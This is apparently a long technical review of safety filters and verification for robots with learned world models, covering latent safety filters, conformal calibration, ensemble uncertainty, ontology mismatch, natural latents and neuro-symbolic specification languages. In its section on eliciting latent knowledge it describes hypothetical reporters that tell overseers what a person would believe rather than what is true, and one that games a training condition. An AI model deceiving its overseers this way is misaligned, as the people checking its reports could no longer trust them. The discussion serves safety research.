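Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this last case with a real robot arm and two cooking tasks. They distinguish estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the system is violating the safety rule now, as when a worker is hidden behind a pallet within a metre of the robot. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably predicted from the observations, as when a worker is about to step out from behind a distant corner.

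For the first task they used a latent safety filter, which checks each action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes. A classifier ℓ gives every latent state a margin, which is negative if the state is a failure. From this the filter learns a value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(f(z, a))},

the worst margin the robot will meet from z onwards if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means that the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. The filter lets an action through if the value stays above a small threshold, and otherwise replaces it with the safest action it has learned.

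A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan by remote control. The ordinary controller left the pan on the heat, so the safety filter had to intervene. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the filter with only the colour camera failed in 85 per cent of trials.

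Kim and colleagues measured how much each camera reveals about safety by estimating the mutual information between the encoded observation and the safety label, divided by the label's entropy. This ratio is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the observation removes. They used a linear probe, so the estimate is a lower bound.

| Wax task | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
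| Accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

An accuracy of 0.870 is weak evidence that a classifier detects unsafe states, because most of the data are safe. In a related test on the same task, about 10 per cent of the sequences were unsafe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, would reveal that such a classifier misses every unsafe case, and mutual information would reveal that its answers are uninformative. The figures are rough because the evaluation used only four of the 40 recordings.

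The colour-only filter also failed in an unexpected way. On average it intervened well before the wax overheated, but the action it then chose usually left the pan on the hotplate. Its world model predicted the effects of lifting poorly. In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat while the arm was lifting the pan away from the heat. An auditor who tested only whether the filter intervened in time would have missed this failure.

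The second task was pouring from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill but not what is inside the bottle, while a touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of the contents. The colour images had a normalised mutual information of 0.962 with the current safety label, so they passed the test that had exposed the problem with the wax. The problem in this task appeared only in predictions. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to over half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with touch did so once.

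Average scores also hid this. On held-out recordings, the two models' F1 scores (a common summary of classification errors, with a maximum of 1) were 0.988 and 0.991. But on sequences where the models disagreed, the colour-only model was right about a quarter of the time and the model with touch about three quarters. An auditor with a richer sensor available for testing can use such disagreements to find the cases worth examining.

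### What the remedies cost

Kim and colleagues tried a cheaper remedy for the wax than installing an infrared camera on every robot. They gave the encoder only colour images but trained the model to reconstruct the infrared images too. The robot then needed no infrared camera in use, and with the new filter it lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This improved the model's predictions about the effect of lifting but did not make the temperature visible. The mutual information was 0.15, no better than before. Because the filter still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, it intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared. Early intervention is acceptable for a pan, since taking it off the heat too soon does little harm, but a robot that stopped at every pallet because someone might be behind it would not be much use.

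For the rice they left the model alone and changed the threshold, using conformal calibration. The method needs n known dangerous cases and a tolerated miss rate δ:

1. Record the danger score that the model gives each case.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the k-th lowest, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.
4. Refuse any action that scores at or above the threshold.

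If a new dangerous case comes from the same distribution as the others, its chance of scoring below the threshold is at most δ, however inaccurate the model is. With 50 spills and a tolerated rate of 12 per cent, k is 6. The threshold was a failure probability of 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, because the colour-only model gave a low probability to many real spills.

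Both filters then allowed 14 per cent of the pours from a full bottle. The filter with touch allowed 60 per cent of the pours from an empty bottle, which are harmless, and the colour-only filter allowed 18 per cent. The colour-only filter therefore met its target by refusing more than 80 per cent of pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

The maze experiment exposes a different weakness. The tolerated miss rate is an average over all dangers. Mootz and colleagues set it at 2 per cent, and the filter on the world model's latent state missed 1.8 per cent of all collisions but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. Suppose people are involved in 1 per cent of the warehouse robot's potential collisions and shelves in the rest. A filter that misses every person and 1 per cent of the shelves still meets a 2 per cent target. The engineers should therefore calibrate only on cases involving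 people. For k to be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, so a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 dangerous cases just to set the threshold.

### Whether a model can flag what it does not represent

If the engineers can't list every danger, they might instead have the robot avoid anything unfamiliar. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain forbidden region. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so an ordinary safety filter would have approved the manoeuvre.

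The safety filter UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next latent state from the same data. Their predictions tend to match on familiar transitions and differ on unfamiliar ones. If the predictions for a transition differ by more than a threshold ε, UNISafe treats it as a failure and learns to avoid it like a known danger. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the failure rate was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. The share of trials that timed out rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

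Seo and colleagues also set ε by conformal calibration, but they calibrate on familiar data because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar data. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

Later work has found cases in which disagreement stays low although the model is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed with one another, and UNISafe let the car crash. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states drifted back towards familiar ones, so disagreement fell while the real error remained high. The paper presents the visual evidence for this drift as observations,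 not definitive findings. If the same drift happens in a warehouse, a rollout that begins with a worker in an unusual posture could turn into an ordinary empty aisle while the model appears more certain with every step.

Cao and Bansal propose measuring the error directly. At each step, their filter compares the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It then evaluates safety at the worst latent state within a certain distance of the next prediction, and it increases that distance when recent errors have been large. On the slippery patch, this made the filter steer away in time. In tests with a real arm and delayed images, it rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. They acknowledge that the method is reactive, since the filter can measure an error only after the model has made it.

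None of these signals can detect something the encoder leaves out completely. If an aisle with a worker and an empty aisle have the same latent state, every network in UNISafe receives the same input in both cases, so the disagreement is the same. Comparing predicted and inferred latent states doesn't help either, because the worker is missing from both. The prediction error would rise only when the worker affected something the encoder does represent, for instance by stopping the robot's wheels.

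A warning about the worker has to come from something that bypasses the latent state. If the model has a decoder, the engineers can compare the decoded picture with the camera image. This comparison can make an omission obvious when it happens, even if training barely penalises it. In the earlier calculation, leaving out the person added almost nothing to the loss over the whole training set, but in the one frame that contains the person, it adds 0.005 × 0.25 = 0.00125, more than twelve times the typical error of 0.0001.

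Hansen and Wang report a similar contrast on a larger scale. When their model encoded and decoded an unfamiliar maze, the decoded image could place the agent and goal correctly but show the walls of a maze from the training data. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the model's squared reconstruction error was roughly 120 times that on familiar ones. A large error doesn't reveal its cause, so the robot would have to slow down for any object the model failed to reconstruct, including a new kind of box. A worker in grey overalls on a grey floor might also fail to raise the error much.

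### Staged and simulated hazards

The most direct way to deal with rare states is to create the missing examples, by staging scenes with mannequins or rendering them in a simulator. Seo and colleagues found that this works better than relying on unfamiliarity alone. A version of their filter that trained only on successful runs, and so had to treat every failure as unfamiliar, failed in 28 per cent of the block trials, compared with 20 per cent for the version that also trained on failures. For a similar task with a real Jenga tower, 90 of their 720 training recordings were failures. Toppling a tower 90 times is easy, but engineers cannot collect real collisions with people in the same way.

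Hansen and Wang reduced prediction errors modestly by sampling their 200 training tasks equally instead of in proportion to the length of their recordings. They also collected 50 new recordings for each of the ten unfamiliar tasks, and the results depended heavily on how the agent behaved in them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a planner using the model scored 0.28 before any new data, 0.36 after recordings of people playing, and 0.16 after recordings in which the agent did nothing. It scored 0.33 when they used the model to choose actions whose outcomes it was likely to get wrong. This method of exploration is sensible in a simulator, but not in a warehouse with people in it.

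The low score for doing nothing suggests that a mannequin standing still in front of a parked robot would teach a model little. The robot should approach at different speeds while the mannequin moves, kneels and disappears behind things. More realistic movement would not fix some other problems with staging. The encoder may learn features that distinguish mannequins from people. A simulator may give the model information that the real camera lacks, such as a glow on every hot pan, and the estimation gap would then appear only in use. Oversampling dangerous states also makes a model that predicts probabilities overestimate how often people appear, so the engineers should recalibrate it on ordinary data.

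### How many dangerous cases a test needs

After training, the engineers need separate dangerous cases to estimate how often the readout misses a person. Suppose its true miss rate is p. The probability that it makes no mistake in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

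To bound the miss rate at 1 in 1,000, the readout must therefore get about 3,000 cases in a row right. If it makes one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in total. By this method, the wax experiment's 20 successful lifts in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. Kim and colleagues use a more cautious two-sided interval and put the true success rate between 80 and 100 per cent.

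A robot that meets one kneeling worker a month would need 250 years to encounter 3,000 cases. Staging them at five minutes each takes 250 hours, which is expensive but possible. The cases have to be independent, so consecutive frames of one volunteer count as roughly one case. The bound also applies only to the mixture of scenes in the test, so if all the volunteers wear vests, it doesn't cover visitors in dark coats.

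A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough either. If 100 robots each come within a metre of a person ten times a day, that rate means an average of one miss a day.

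## When the model's categories differ from the specification's

The warehouse rule distinguishes people from everything else, whereas a delivery robot's model may only distinguish obstacles from free floor. The model and the specification then have different ontologies, meaning they describe the world in terms of different things and distinctions. More footage and better cameras may not fix this mismatch, though they help when a model has too little evidence about people.

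### The expressibility condition

Let e(s) again be the latent state that the encoder infers in world state s, and let p(s) be true when a person is within one metre in that state. A readout r can replace p without error if r(e(s)) = p(s) for every s. Such a readout exists exactly when

e(s₁) = e(s₂) implies p(s₁) = p(s₂).

Engineers can express a rule over latent states only if it gives the same answer for any two world states that the encoder merges. A readout r gives one answer for each latent state z, so it cannot be right about two merged states that need different answers. If all the world states that share z have the same answer, r(z) can be that answer.

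This requirement is weaker than faithfulness, which requires that no two states share a code. An encoder can merge red boxes with blue ones, since the rule treats them alike. It can also separate people in red caps from people in blue caps, because a readout can output "yes" for both. The model's categories can therefore differ greatly from the specification's while still allowing a readout to apply the rule correctly.

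### A box and a person on the floor

Suppose the robot has a reward-based world model like TD-MPC2, and it earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per second. A box in the aisle and a worker who has collapsed there would each force a 20-second detour. Neither moves, and the robot in the logs has never driven into either, so an encoder that merges them into "aisle blocked" predicts every reward correctly. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on an AI safety forum, gives the similar example of an AI trained to drive a car, which doesn't need to keep information about planes overhead.

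The model's categories can still express the rule "never drive into an obstacle", but not "call for help if a person is lying in an aisle". Suppose 2,000 boxes block an aisle for every worker who collapses there. A readout that always classifies the obstacle as a box is right 99.95 per cent of the time but never calls for help. A cautious readout that treats every blocked aisle as an emergency raises 2,000 false alarms for each real one. More labels cannot improve this trade-off. Caution causes much less disruption under the slowing rule, because the robot can slow down near every obstacle and the verifier can prove that it does.

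There is some evidence that models group states by what their training task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to predict moves in Othello, then retrained the networks to output the board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

In another test, they retrained the networks on small datasets that gave each board a random 0 or 1, then compared the networks' answers for new sequences of moves. Answers for different boards were more alike when those boards allowed the same moves. In one network, a Transformer, learning to predict moves had lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62 (1 is perfect) for telling different boards apart, but had hardly changed the score for treating identical boards alike. The distinction may still have been present in the activations,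 since other researchers have read the board from Othello models with linear probes.

### Absent, scattered or vague

A readout for "person" may keep failing because the latent state doesn't distinguish people from other objects, as with the collapsed worker and the box. Paired scenes like those in the maze experiment can reveal this. If this is the cause, the model needs different training or another sensor.

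The distinction may also be present but spread across several of the model's categories. A model could have categories for upright walkers, seated drivers and low obstacles covered in cloth, each including some people. A correct readout then exists, but it has to be trained on labelled examples of each group of people. If one group makes up a thousandth of all images of people, a random sample of 500 such images has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of it. The engineers could instead cluster unlabelled latent states and label a few images from each cluster.

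Sometimes the human concept is vague. To check whether it is, the engineers can give several people all the facts, including what the camera doesn't show, and see whether they still disagree. If they do, the safety team has to set a precise boundary before any encoder can learn it, much as Kim and colleagues replaced "overheating" with a limit of 72°C.

A mannequin is clearly not a person, so it isn't a vague case of the concept, although the camera may not show the difference. In use, mistaking a mannequin for a person is harmless because it only makes the robot slow down. The confusion matters more when engineers stage hazards with mannequins and label them "person", because the readout may then learn "human shape" and miss a worker curled up under a coat.

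The information needed to interpret a reflection is usually scattered across the latent state. Suppose a worker behind the robot is reflected in a polished steel door and appears to be ahead of it. The latent state may encode the human figure and the position of the door, but the readout has to combine them to locate the worker. Training the readout to ignore figures in the door would be dangerous, because a reflection may be the only sign of someone approaching from behind.

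The rule is vague about people inside vehicles. If the side of a forklift is 80 centimetres from the robot and the driver's body is 1.3 metres away, people who know both measurements can still disagree about whether a person is "within one metre". The answer depends on whether the rule is meant only to stop the robot from crushing people or also to stop it from jolting them. The team could settle this by writing "any part of a person or of an occupied vehicle", but the encoder would then have to represent whether a vehicle is occupied, which tinted windows may hide.

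### Why a learned ontology may not match ours

The argument that learned ontologies need not match human ones has four premises:

1. People write specifications in an ontology that they understand.
2. Training favours whatever ontology predicts well, whether or not people understand it.
3. Models with very different ontologies can predict equally well, and an unfamiliar one may predict better.
4. Labels from people do not determine the correct translation between the two ontologies.

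If all four are true, a readout can fit every label and still represent something other than the concept in the specification.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early discussion of this problem in an agent that replaces its own model of the world. Suppose a programmer defines the agent's goal as keeping a region at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal no longer refers to anything in the model, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

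De Blanc proposes a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that the agent can evaluate the old goal on φ(new state). He chooses the map that best lets each model simulate the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. In an audit, the readout serves as φ.

In de Blanc's test, an agent's goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, and it then learns that there are five. The program mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. The goal was still to stand at the right end, as hoped. But this agent can detect when it is at either end, which makes those states easy to match. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too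 slow for large ontologies.

### Causal abstraction

The idea that translation and prediction should fit together is also central to causal abstraction, a formal account of when a coarse description is true of a finer model. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a version in 2017, and Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern refined it in 2019. For a world model, let τ turn each detailed state into a coarse one, and let F̄ predict the next coarse state. The coarse description is true of the model, relative to a set of actions, if

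τ(f(z, a)) = F̄(τ(z), a) for every state z and every action a in the set.

Suppose the detailed states distinguish a box in the aisle from a worker lying there to reach under a shelf, while the coarse description has only "blocked" and "clear". As long as the robot can only wait or drive round, "blocked" is always followed by "blocked" (if the worker stays put), so the coarse description is true. If engineers then fit a horn, the worker will move when it sounds, but the box won't. Sounding the horn when the aisle is "blocked" can now lead to either "clear" or "blocked", so F̄ cannot exist. New equipment can make an audited set of categories false even when the encoder hasn't changed.

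A verifier that rolls out the detailed model and applies a readout at every step needs accurate rollouts and an expressible rule, but not causal abstraction. Causal abstraction matters if the engineers want to replace the learned model with a smaller one that people can read. The smaller model could not track only whether a person is within one metre, because the next value of that variable depends on where the person is walking.

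Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2021. They copy part of a network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another, and check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. Passing this test means little if τ is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

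### What is so and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, addresses the fourth premise, about labels. The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. Some plans would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, and the predictor must somehow represent the swap to predict the video correctly. The owners therefore train a reporter, a readout that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?"

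Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. The human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe. If the training set contains only cases that people judge correctly, both fit it perfectly, and nobody knows which one training will produce. If the training set includes people's mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

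This can happen in the warehouse even with an ordinary model. Suppose the latent state keeps track of a worker who has just stepped behind a pallet, 80 centimetres from the robot. Someone labelling single camera frames can't see the worker and marks "no person". Training then penalises a readout that correctly reports a person and rewards one that predicts what the labeller would see. Labels from a ceiling camera that can see behind the pallet would reward the correct report instead.

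Christiano and colleagues consider extra sensors inadequate, because a sufficiently capable planner might find ways to make those readings misleading too. They consider having AI assistants teach people more about the world before they label data, but a reporter could then simulate a better-informed person. They also consider having people adopt the most predictive model available, but that model may not represent a diamond at all. Finding which parts of such a model correspond to familiar things is the problem they call ontology identification.

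Penalising complicated reporters may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but the direct translator's complexity can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator needs a long definition of "person", while the human simulator stays the same size. Rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state can also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that meets this condition by using the state as a random seed to choose among the answers a person would find plausible.

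These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, and they don't estimate how often such cases would occur. They also set borderline cases aside, and were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty. The arguments are stronger for systems that predict things nobody can check than for a warehouse robot, where people can usually check by walking round the pallet.

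### Natural latents

The main theoretical reply is that some concepts are hard to avoid. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept before they hear the word. Their theory starts with two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as footage from two cameras. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

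- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: Λ can be computed from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Any small chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, one chunk provides almost no further information about a distant one.

The central theorem is that a latent variable that mediates between the observables determines every variable that is redundant across them. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. The two observables are independent given Λ, so computing Λ′ from each of them gives two results that are also independent given Λ. These results are always equal, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so Λ′ is fixed once Λ is known.

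Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each agent has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the other agent's latent, however different the agents' ontologies are. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee, because the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable.

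An auditor can use the theorem to identify when a latent state must contain a particular fact. "A person is lying in the aisle" is redundant if each camera's footage alone is enough to establish it. Any latent state that accounts for everything the two cameras have in common must then contain that fact. The reward-trained model's latent state doesn't account for everything they have in common. Given only "aisle blocked", the cameras are still dependent, because they both show arms and legs or both show cardboard.

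Natural latents may not exist, and the useful ones are mostly approximate. The theorem allows for approximation, but an approximate guarantee is weak for rare dangers. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and takes the median of a batch. The bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. If one image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the aisle, the entropy of that fact is about 0.0015 bits. A model could therefore omit the person completely and still satisfy a guarantee of 0.12 bits. Even an exact guarantee would establish only that the information is present in the model, not that an auditor could recover it.

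### Do models converge?

The best-known empirical case for shared concepts is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. For one of their measures, they found each input's nearest neighbours in both networks and counted how many the two lists shared.

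Later tests support a narrower claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that many similarity scores rise by chance when representations have more dimensions. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also favours deeper networks. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs to see what scores chance alone would produce. The convergence in global structure then largely disappeared. Networks still shared nearest neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours did not converge.

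*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But separately trained vision and language models are still much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

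Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested the idea on versions of DINO-WM that used different frozen image encoders. During training, the dynamics models built on other Transformer encoders mostly became more similar to a reference version. The similarity of the one built on ResNet, an older convolutional network, stayed near its low starting value. All the dynamics models had the same architecture and learned the same tasks, so agreement among them is less surprising than agreement between independently designed systems would be.

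None of this measures agreement with people. Two reward-trained models that both merge boxes with collapsed workers would agree perfectly with each other. If only one model merged them, and one image in 10,000 showed a collapsed worker, the average overlap between neighbours would hardly change.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that completely understanding an AI's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Engineers could then define a goal in terms of the thing they care about rather than its effect on sensors, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on it. The essay gives two reasons to expect world models to be readable. First, efficient abstractions are features of the world, so different minds should find the same ones. Second, the other parts of an AI need to look things up in its world model, which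 should favour a consistent format that researchers could decode all at once.

According to the essay, the present evidence is mixed. For example, researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the edited model doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the essay is right about readability, auditors could at least see where a model's categories differ from theirs. But the essay's reasoning about planes and cars implies that the model may have discarded distinctions the specification needs.

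### Planets and the force of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model that predicts accurately has learned the expected concepts. They trained a Transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then retrained it on a small number of examples to output the force of gravity on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's laws, but the predicted forces were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for a formula that described these forces, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

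Missing information may explain part of this failure, since the force depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects its path. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found other causes that engineers can repair. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which ones were neighbours. A linear probe on those symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to stop errors from growing. They also varied how many past positions the model received:

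| Best linear probe (R²) | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape of the elliptical orbit | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions, the model represents force, as Newton's account does, but with 100 it represents the ellipse, as Kepler's does. In these simulations the position alone determines the force, so information about the force was available in both cases, and only how easily a simple readout could extract it changed.

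This is a substantive reply to Vafa and colleagues, because a general restriction produced the desired concept without anyone building in the law of gravity. But it also supports the premise that predicting well doesn't make a model more likely to learn the concepts people want. The model given 100 past positions predicted more accurately but represented force less well, so a team choosing by prediction error would have picked it.

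A short memory made this model represent force, but the warehouse engineers have no restriction that would make a model represent people as reliably. They could add labels to the training loss instead, though this helped only a little in the maze experiment.

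## Learned concept predicates inside a safety proof

Suppose the warehouse engineers nevertheless find a readout r that passes their tests, and they add it to the safety rule, so that the robot must move slowly whenever r(z) is true. The readout is now a learned predicate, a trained classifier used as a true-or-false term in a specification. When the verifier approves a plan, it has proved only that the robot never moves fast in a predicted state where r(z) is true, which doesn't guarantee that the robot never moves fast near a person. If r misses a visitor in a dark coat, r(z) is false, so the rule permits any speed and the proof remains valid. If r(z) were always false, every plan would provably satisfy the rule.

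Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications as well as world models. Their specification levels run from 0 (none) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything people might want). At Level 3, people write formal rules by hand for properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as a speed limit. A Level 4 specification has logic at the top and neural components that link certain human concepts to physical states, so the warehouse rule belongs there. At Level 5, AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited. Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 lets engineers use concepts like "person" that nobody can define by hand, but they can no longer check the rule just by reading it.

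### Specification networks

Consider a network f that steers a car from camera images, and the rule that the car must brake when a stop sign appears. To write this rule in terms of pixels, someone would have to describe every possible stop sign from every angle. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, instead train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and use it in the rule:

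{x₁ = x₂}

y₁ ← f(x₁) and y₂ ← g(x₂)

{if y₂ = yes, then y₁ = decelerate}

They call g a specification network. The top line gives the assumptions about the inputs, here that both networks receive the same image. The middle line runs the networks, and the bottom line gives the condition their outputs must meet. Rules in this language, NESAL, can include any number of networks.

To check a rule, the verifier turns all the networks into one formula with a variable for each neuron. For the most common type of neuron, the formula states that the output equals the weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. A solver then searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs anything except "decelerate". If the solver proves that there is no such image, the rule holds for every possible image. If it finds such an image, the engineers can look at it.

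Verification assumes that g detects stop signs. If f and g both miss faded signs, no image of a faded sign violates the rule. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f and preferably using a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference networks.

Xie and colleagues tested a simplified rule on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, which requires f to output a certain class whenever g detects it. The solver proved the rule for every traffic-sign network. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. They suspect that the traffic-sign networks satisfied the rule because the images had been shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. A proof like this doesn't show that g is accurate, since the rule becomes easier to satisfy the fewer signs g detects.

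Most possible images are random noise, and a counterexample made of noise is of little use. Xie and colleagues therefore add an autoencoder and apply the rule only to images that it reconstructs with a small error. The counterexamples they show for digits then look like digits. Exempting all other images is dangerous for a safety rule, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary warehouse images may reconstruct a kneeling worker badly, and the proof would then not cover that worker.

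The networks in these tests were tiny, with at most 35 neurons per hidden layer. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that solver-based methods cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks. Suitable tools are also lacking. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that mainstream specification languages cannot express properties of several networks at once. In the warehouse, reading out the concept with a linear probe would add only one inequality to the formula, but a ten-step rollout would add ten copies of the dynamics network.

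### Con_spec

It is also possible to avoid training a new network for every concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns pictures and text into vectors, which point in similar directions if the picture matches the text. Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic predicates, which engineers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

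- con₁ > con₂: the image matches the first concept more strongly than the second.
- predict(c): the classifier under test outputs class c.

An example rule is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears,

so the classifier should output "truck" only for images that match "wheels" better than "ears".

The direction for "wheels" is the average of CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels. To apply it to a different classifier, Mangal and colleagues fit an affine map from that classifier's internal vector w to CLIP's vector, z = Mw + d. The strength of a concept with direction q is the cosine of the angle between z and q:

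(z·q) / (‖z‖ ‖q‖).

When the verifier compares two concepts, ‖z‖ appears on both sides and cancels, so "wheels > ears" is a linear inequality in w. In the test classifier, the final step from w to the class is also linear. The solver takes only a few seconds per rule because it doesn't have to process the encoder, by far the largest part of the network.

This speed requires more trust in CLIP and the affine map. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts. They checked this interpretation by measuring how often test images of trucks satisfied rules such as "wheels > ears". The rates were consistently high except for rules about the concept "text". The affine map was less reliable, with an R² of 0.79. In one example, the classifier classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the original image correctly, but it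 also output "ship" when given the classifier's vector through the map. A concept check that starts from the classifier's vector can therefore repeat the classifier's mistakes.

The solver also needs a defined set of vectors to search. Mangal and colleagues took the images that the classifier labels as trucks and recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers in w. These ranges define a box, which contains many vectors that no image produces. For example, if two images have the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0). The solver found violations in these boxes, and the researchers attribute many of the violations to such vectors. Smaller boxes had smaller violations. Two of the eleven small boxes for trucks had no violations, but each of those two contained only one valid input. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions.

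Con_spec would also be awkward for the warehouse rule because it compares concepts instead of detecting them. If a worker stands next to both the robot and a large forklift, "person > forklift" may well be false even though a person is present. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) adds that similarity to a caption can be ambiguous and may not distinguish concepts that look alike, such as a circle and an octagon. A caption about a person "within one metre" seems even less likely to work.

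Dankworth and Schwalbe prefer to attach small linear readouts to the network's own hidden layers, much as the warehouse engineers did. They propose searching for tiny changes to an image that make the network break a rule such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". The search could find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign even though its "octagonal" readout no longer responds. Their paper presents the idea and some supporting proofs, but the practical benefits remain hypotheses.

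*Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes SemaLens, a tool that would extract concepts and spatial relations from each image and use temporal logic to connect the images in a sequence. Engineers could then express rules such as "after a person has been close, stay slow for two seconds". But such a rule would still depend on the vision-language model recognising the person.

### An error budget

The effect of the readout's mistakes on a safety proof can be calculated. Suppose the robot takes T steps, and call a step harmful if the robot moves fast while a person is within one metre. Three quantities matter:

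- δ, the proved bound: the model's probability that the robot moves fast at some step while the readout outputs "yes" is at most δ.
- η, the model's error: in the real warehouse, this probability may be higher by up to η.
- q, the silent-harm rate: at each step, the probability that the step is harmful and the readout outputs "no" is at most q.

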